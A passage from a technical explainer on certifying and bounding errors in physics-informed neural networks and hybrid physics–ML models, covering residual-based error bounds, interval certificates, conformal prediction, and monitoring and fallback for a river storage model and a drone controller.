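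In flight tests, after training on under six minutes of manual flight, the controller reduced the height error on landing from 13 cm to zero and the sideways drift by up to 90%. On a path that crossed the edge of a table, the height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 cm. Without spectral normalisation, the controller could give unexpected commands that led to a crash. The baseline controller had no model of the ground's effect, so these tests don't show how the network compares with a controller that uses the conventional formula. However, the network predicted the force near the ground better than that formula did.

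### From a small residual to a small error

Suppose the stated equation is dx/dt = F(x), and a prediction φ satisfies it only approximately, with a residual |dφ/dt − F(φ)| of at most ε. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of F. Two things then increase the error E: the equation can amplify the existing error at a rate of at most L·E, and the residual adds at most ε. If the prediction starts from the correct value, this gives

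E(t) ≤ ε(e^(Lt) − 1)/L

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound with an extra term, E(0)·e^(Lt), for error in the starting value. With no starting error, ε = 0.001 and L = 1, the bound is about 0.15 at t = 5 and 22 at t = 10. For the bound to stay within 0.15 until t = 10, the residual would have to be about 150 times smaller.

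The formula also applies to a hybrid model whose correction is bounded by b. The model's output satisfies the physics equation with a residual of at most b, so replacing ε with b gives an upper bound on the distance between that output and the solution of the physics equation alone.

The bound is far too pessimistic for systems in which errors fade. For the single store with k = 20 days and a residual of 0.1 mm a day, L is 1/20, and the bound after a year is 169 kilometres of water, although the storage error can't exceed 2 mm. The bound is so loose because L measures how strongly the outflow responds to storage, but not in which direction.

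*Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov, 2026) uses a one-sided Lipschitz constant μ, which, unlike L, keeps the sign. For the store, μ is −1/20, and replacing L with μ in the same formula gives the correct 2 mm. For a nonlinear equation, the modeller determines μ for a particular region of states, and the guarantee holds only while both the true and the predicted state are certain to stay in that region.

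Huseynov and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the error, which can prove that a prediction is bad. An upper bound alone can't show whether the prediction is poor or the bound is loose. For dx/dt = x, with a starting error of 0.01 and a residual of at most 0.001, the error at t = 5 must lie between 1.34 and 1.63. If the network satisfies the starting condition exactly, the lower bound drops to zero. For linear equations, they recover some of the lost information from the sign of the residual.

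*Learn and Verify* (2026) instead uses networks to form upper and lower limits on the solution of an ordinary differential equation. In the store, a curve that starts no lower than the true storage and always drains a little too slowly never falls below it. A computer only has to check that the curve drains too slowly at every moment. The distance between the upper and lower curves then bounds the error without an exponential factor.

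### Certifying the residual over a whole region

All the bounds that start from a residual need its largest value anywhere in the region, which a sample can miss. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) examined a published network for the diffusion–sorption equation, which describes how contaminants spread in groundwater. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 in 10,000 random points, but 21.09 in a million points.

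A certificate uses intervals instead of points. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does x², and x − x² must therefore lie between −1 and 1. These bounds are correct but wider than the real range, which is 0 to 0.25, because the calculation bounds x and x² separately even though both depend on the same x. Splitting the interval into ten equal parts and repeating the calculation for each narrows the bounds to −0.1 and 0.35.

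Eiras and colleagues work through a network in a similar way, layer by layer. Instead of fixed limits, they use straight lines above and below each quantity, which preserve some of the connection with the input. They do the same for the derivatives that appear in the equation. Their program then repeatedly splits the part of the region where the certified limits are furthest from the sampled values, two million times for each residual:

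| Equation | Largest squared residual in a million samples | Certified limit | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

These times are for a laptop, and all four networks have only two inputs, time and one space coordinate. The first three each took less than half an hour to train. Eiras and colleagues expect looser limits for equations with higher derivatives and for problems that need larger networks.

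They also give no formal guarantee about the error in the solution. The Allen–Cahn network had a large residual but a mean solution error of only 0.0079, so the residual alone is a poor measure of accuracy.

### Faster certificates and loose error bounds

Turning a certified bound on the residual into a bound on the solution error requires a stability estimate for the equation. For the Poisson equation −u″ = a on the interval from 0 to 1, with fixed end values, a residual that never exceeds ε in magnitude produces an error of at most εx(1 − x)/2, the error from a constant residual of ε. This bound is largest at the midpoint, where it equals ε/8.

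Mukherjee and colleagues applied such estimates to several equations. For the Poisson equation on a square, their certified limit on the error was 0.0040, and the actual error was 0.0018. For the wave equation, the limit was also about twice the error. For the Van der Pol oscillator at the highest stiffness they tried, the limit for one of its two variables was 0.23, almost 200 times the error of 0.0012.

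*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) extended the method to neural operators, which take a whole function as input. Standard verification covers only the values at grid points. In one example, adding bumps between eight grid points leaves all eight values unchanged but shifts the true output by 0.1 everywhere. The extended method therefore carries upper and lower limits through the network for the entire function, including between grid points.

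They certified all residuals in under ten minutes on one data-centre graphics processor, but the resulting limits on the solution error varied enormously:

| Equation | Computing time | Actual error | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 29 seconds | 0.0031 | 0.016 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 9 minutes | 0.0049 | 0.37 |
| Burgers | 6 minutes | 0.0024 | 1.0 |
| Helmholtz | 38 seconds | 0.0007 | 18 |

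The figures for Burgers are root mean squares over the region, and the others are maxima. The residual limits were tight, so the gap comes from the stability estimates. The Helmholtz equation describes waves close to resonance, where a force at the resonant frequency has a large effect. The estimate must cover a residual at that frequency, even if the network's real residual is very different.

In chaotic systems, the exponential factor makes any long-range error bound useless, but a certified residual can still reveal a failure. Hsiang and colleagues used a network to simulate a chaotic equation for 25 steps, each starting from the previous output. The residual stayed below 10 for eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 as sharp features formed in the predicted field, even though the field's amplitude still looked moderate.

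They also certified a weather network with 572.5 million parameters. For one forecast in July 2023, they proved in 3.6 hours of computation that the network's predicted temperature was at most 47.24 °C everywhere in California, including between grid points. The bound applies only to the network's output, not to the actual weather. They could not certify a residual because such a network has no stated equation.

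Most of these certificates also ignore rounding errors. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) accounts for them in a small example by widening each interval slightly at every step. The network's residual had a root-mean-square value of 0.019 at the 50 training points. The guaranteed limits showed that the residual stayed within about 0.03 in most of the region but rose steeply at both ends.

### Statistical guarantees

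If a certificate takes too much computation or is too loose, conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee. It needs n calibration cases that were not used in training and a score for each, such as the absolute error. The threshold q is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, when the scores are sorted in ascending order. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) uses this rule. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. A new case is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its score is at most q with probability at least 90%.

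Calibration normally requires the true answer for every case. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (Gopakumar et al., 2025) removes this requirement by using the equation's residual as the score. The modeller runs the network on the calibration inputs and measures how closely its outputs satisfy the equation. The guarantee then applies to the residual of a new prediction. Bounding the solution error again requires a stability estimate, and a 90% chance that ε is at most 0.001 is of little use if an ε that small still allows an error of 22.

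The rank argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the probabilities. Storms from a warmer climate are not exchangeable with those on record. *PHDME* (2026) states the assumption but pools several random predictions for each calibration case. Predictions for the same case tend to have similar errors, so the pooled scores are probably not exchangeable with a new case's score.

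Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all cases. If one storm in ten causes a flood, a method whose intervals are wrong in every flood and right otherwise still reaches 90%.

It is also easy to claim a guarantee that is too strong. *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) withdraws its original theorem, which bounded the loss of coverage in a multi-step prediction by the change in the distribution of the inputs. In the counterexample, a quantity x is spread evenly between 1 and 2 and should stay constant, but the model returns 3 − x, so 1.2 becomes 1.8 and 1.8 becomes 1.2. The outputs are still spread evenly between 1 and 2, so the next step receives inputs with the expected distribution, but the final intervals never contain the true value.

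### Do the equations describe the world?

A proof about an equation cannot show that the equation describes the river accurately. Suppose a certificate limits the residual in the single store to 0.01 mm a day. With k = 20 days, the prediction is then within 0.2 mm of the equation's true solution. If the equation itself misstates the outflow by up to 0.5 mm a day, the real storage can differ by up to another 10 mm, and a tighter certificate would reduce only the 0.2 mm.

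This matters most when the equations are learned as well. In *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, Bae, Roh and Choi (2025) train a model of an unknown system together with an observer, an algorithm that estimates the system's full state from incomplete measurements. A third network provides the certificate, a function that measures the distance between two estimates and whose value has to shrink over time. A HardNet layer enforces this by construction, but only for the learned model. For the real system, Bae and colleagues assume that the learned model is accurate enough and prove that the estimate comes close to the true state, but not that the error disappears.

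Nobody can prove this assumption, so the guarantee only moves the problem elsewhere. However, the assumption is now a numerical bound that measurements can show to be wrong. If the real rate of change differs from the model's by at most δ, then δ replaces b, and the error ends within δ/a.

For the store, each day's measured change in storage gives an estimate of this difference. If the difference stays below δ on 300 independent days, one can be 95% confident that it exceeds δ on fewer than 1% of days, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This conclusion holds only for days like those 300. A storm heavier than any in that period could push the difference above δ, so someone has to keep checking it after the model goes into use.

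### What to record

The true outcome is often known late or never, so monitoring has to rely on quantities that are available immediately. One is the size of the learned correction. If it was below 1 mm on nearly all calibration days, a correction of 4 mm today is unusual. When a network sets a parameter such as k, the modeller can record the parameter's value and its distance from the limits of its allowed range.

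For a model with a projection layer, another useful quantity is the distance between the raw and projected outputs. In the earlier example from Min and Azizan, the layer returns [4; 4] both when the raw output is [3; 5], which is forbidden, and when it is already [4; 4]. Only the distance, 1.41 in the first case and zero in the second, distinguishes the two, so the model has to save the raw output.

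A large distance does not always indicate a problem. Training with the layer in place does little to make the network's raw output satisfy the constraint, so the raw output may violate it every day. The modeller can set the warning threshold from distances on ordinary days or add a small penalty on the distance during training.

Completion provides no such signal, because the network never predicts the completed output, but an extra output trained on the same quantity can supply one. In the rain example, the balance gave a 1 mm rise in storage. If an extra output trained on storage gives 4 mm, the 3 mm difference is a reason to look more closely.

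It also helps to keep some known conditions out of training and use them as checks. Once a condition is part of the loss or the architecture, the model will tend to satisfy it even when it is wrong in other ways. The Colorado model, which removed snow from its stores in midwinter, would have failed a daily check that stored snow does not disappear during a hard frost.

### Thresholds and fallback

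The conformal rule can also set the thresholds. If a signal's threshold is its tenth-largest value over 999 ordinary days, it gives a false alarm on at most 1% of similar days. Three such signals could produce up to 11 false alarms a year. Using the largest value instead would reduce this to about one, but the monitor would miss more real faults. The cumulative test that Urbina and colleagues used on water tanks suits slow drift better than a daily threshold.

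A monitor can't detect an override that was present from the start, so only tests before deployment can find it. If the value of k learned in training is half the true value, the large correction that compensates for it appears on every calibration day and looks normal.

After an alarm, the simplest response is to switch off the network and use the physics alone. This requires a separately tuned physics model. The water agency's tests showed that freezing the hybrid's own parameters at their averages is no substitute. The tuned model should always run alongside the hybrid, so that its stores already contain realistic amounts of water when it takes over. The hybrid should return only after the signals have stayed below their thresholds for a while, to avoid constant switching.

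The drone's tracking error is also bounded when the controller falls back to flying without the network. L_a is then zero and the whole aerodynamic force replaces ε_m, so the error settles within the largest aerodynamic force divided by λ. The drone remains under control, but the baseline flights suggest that it may miss its target height by 13 cm.

The physical model can also be wrong in the same conditions that set off the alarm. For the rarest floods on American rivers, HBV alone did about as badly as the LSTM and the hybrid. In such a storm, a forecaster gains little by switching models and should warn users that the forecast is unreliable either way.
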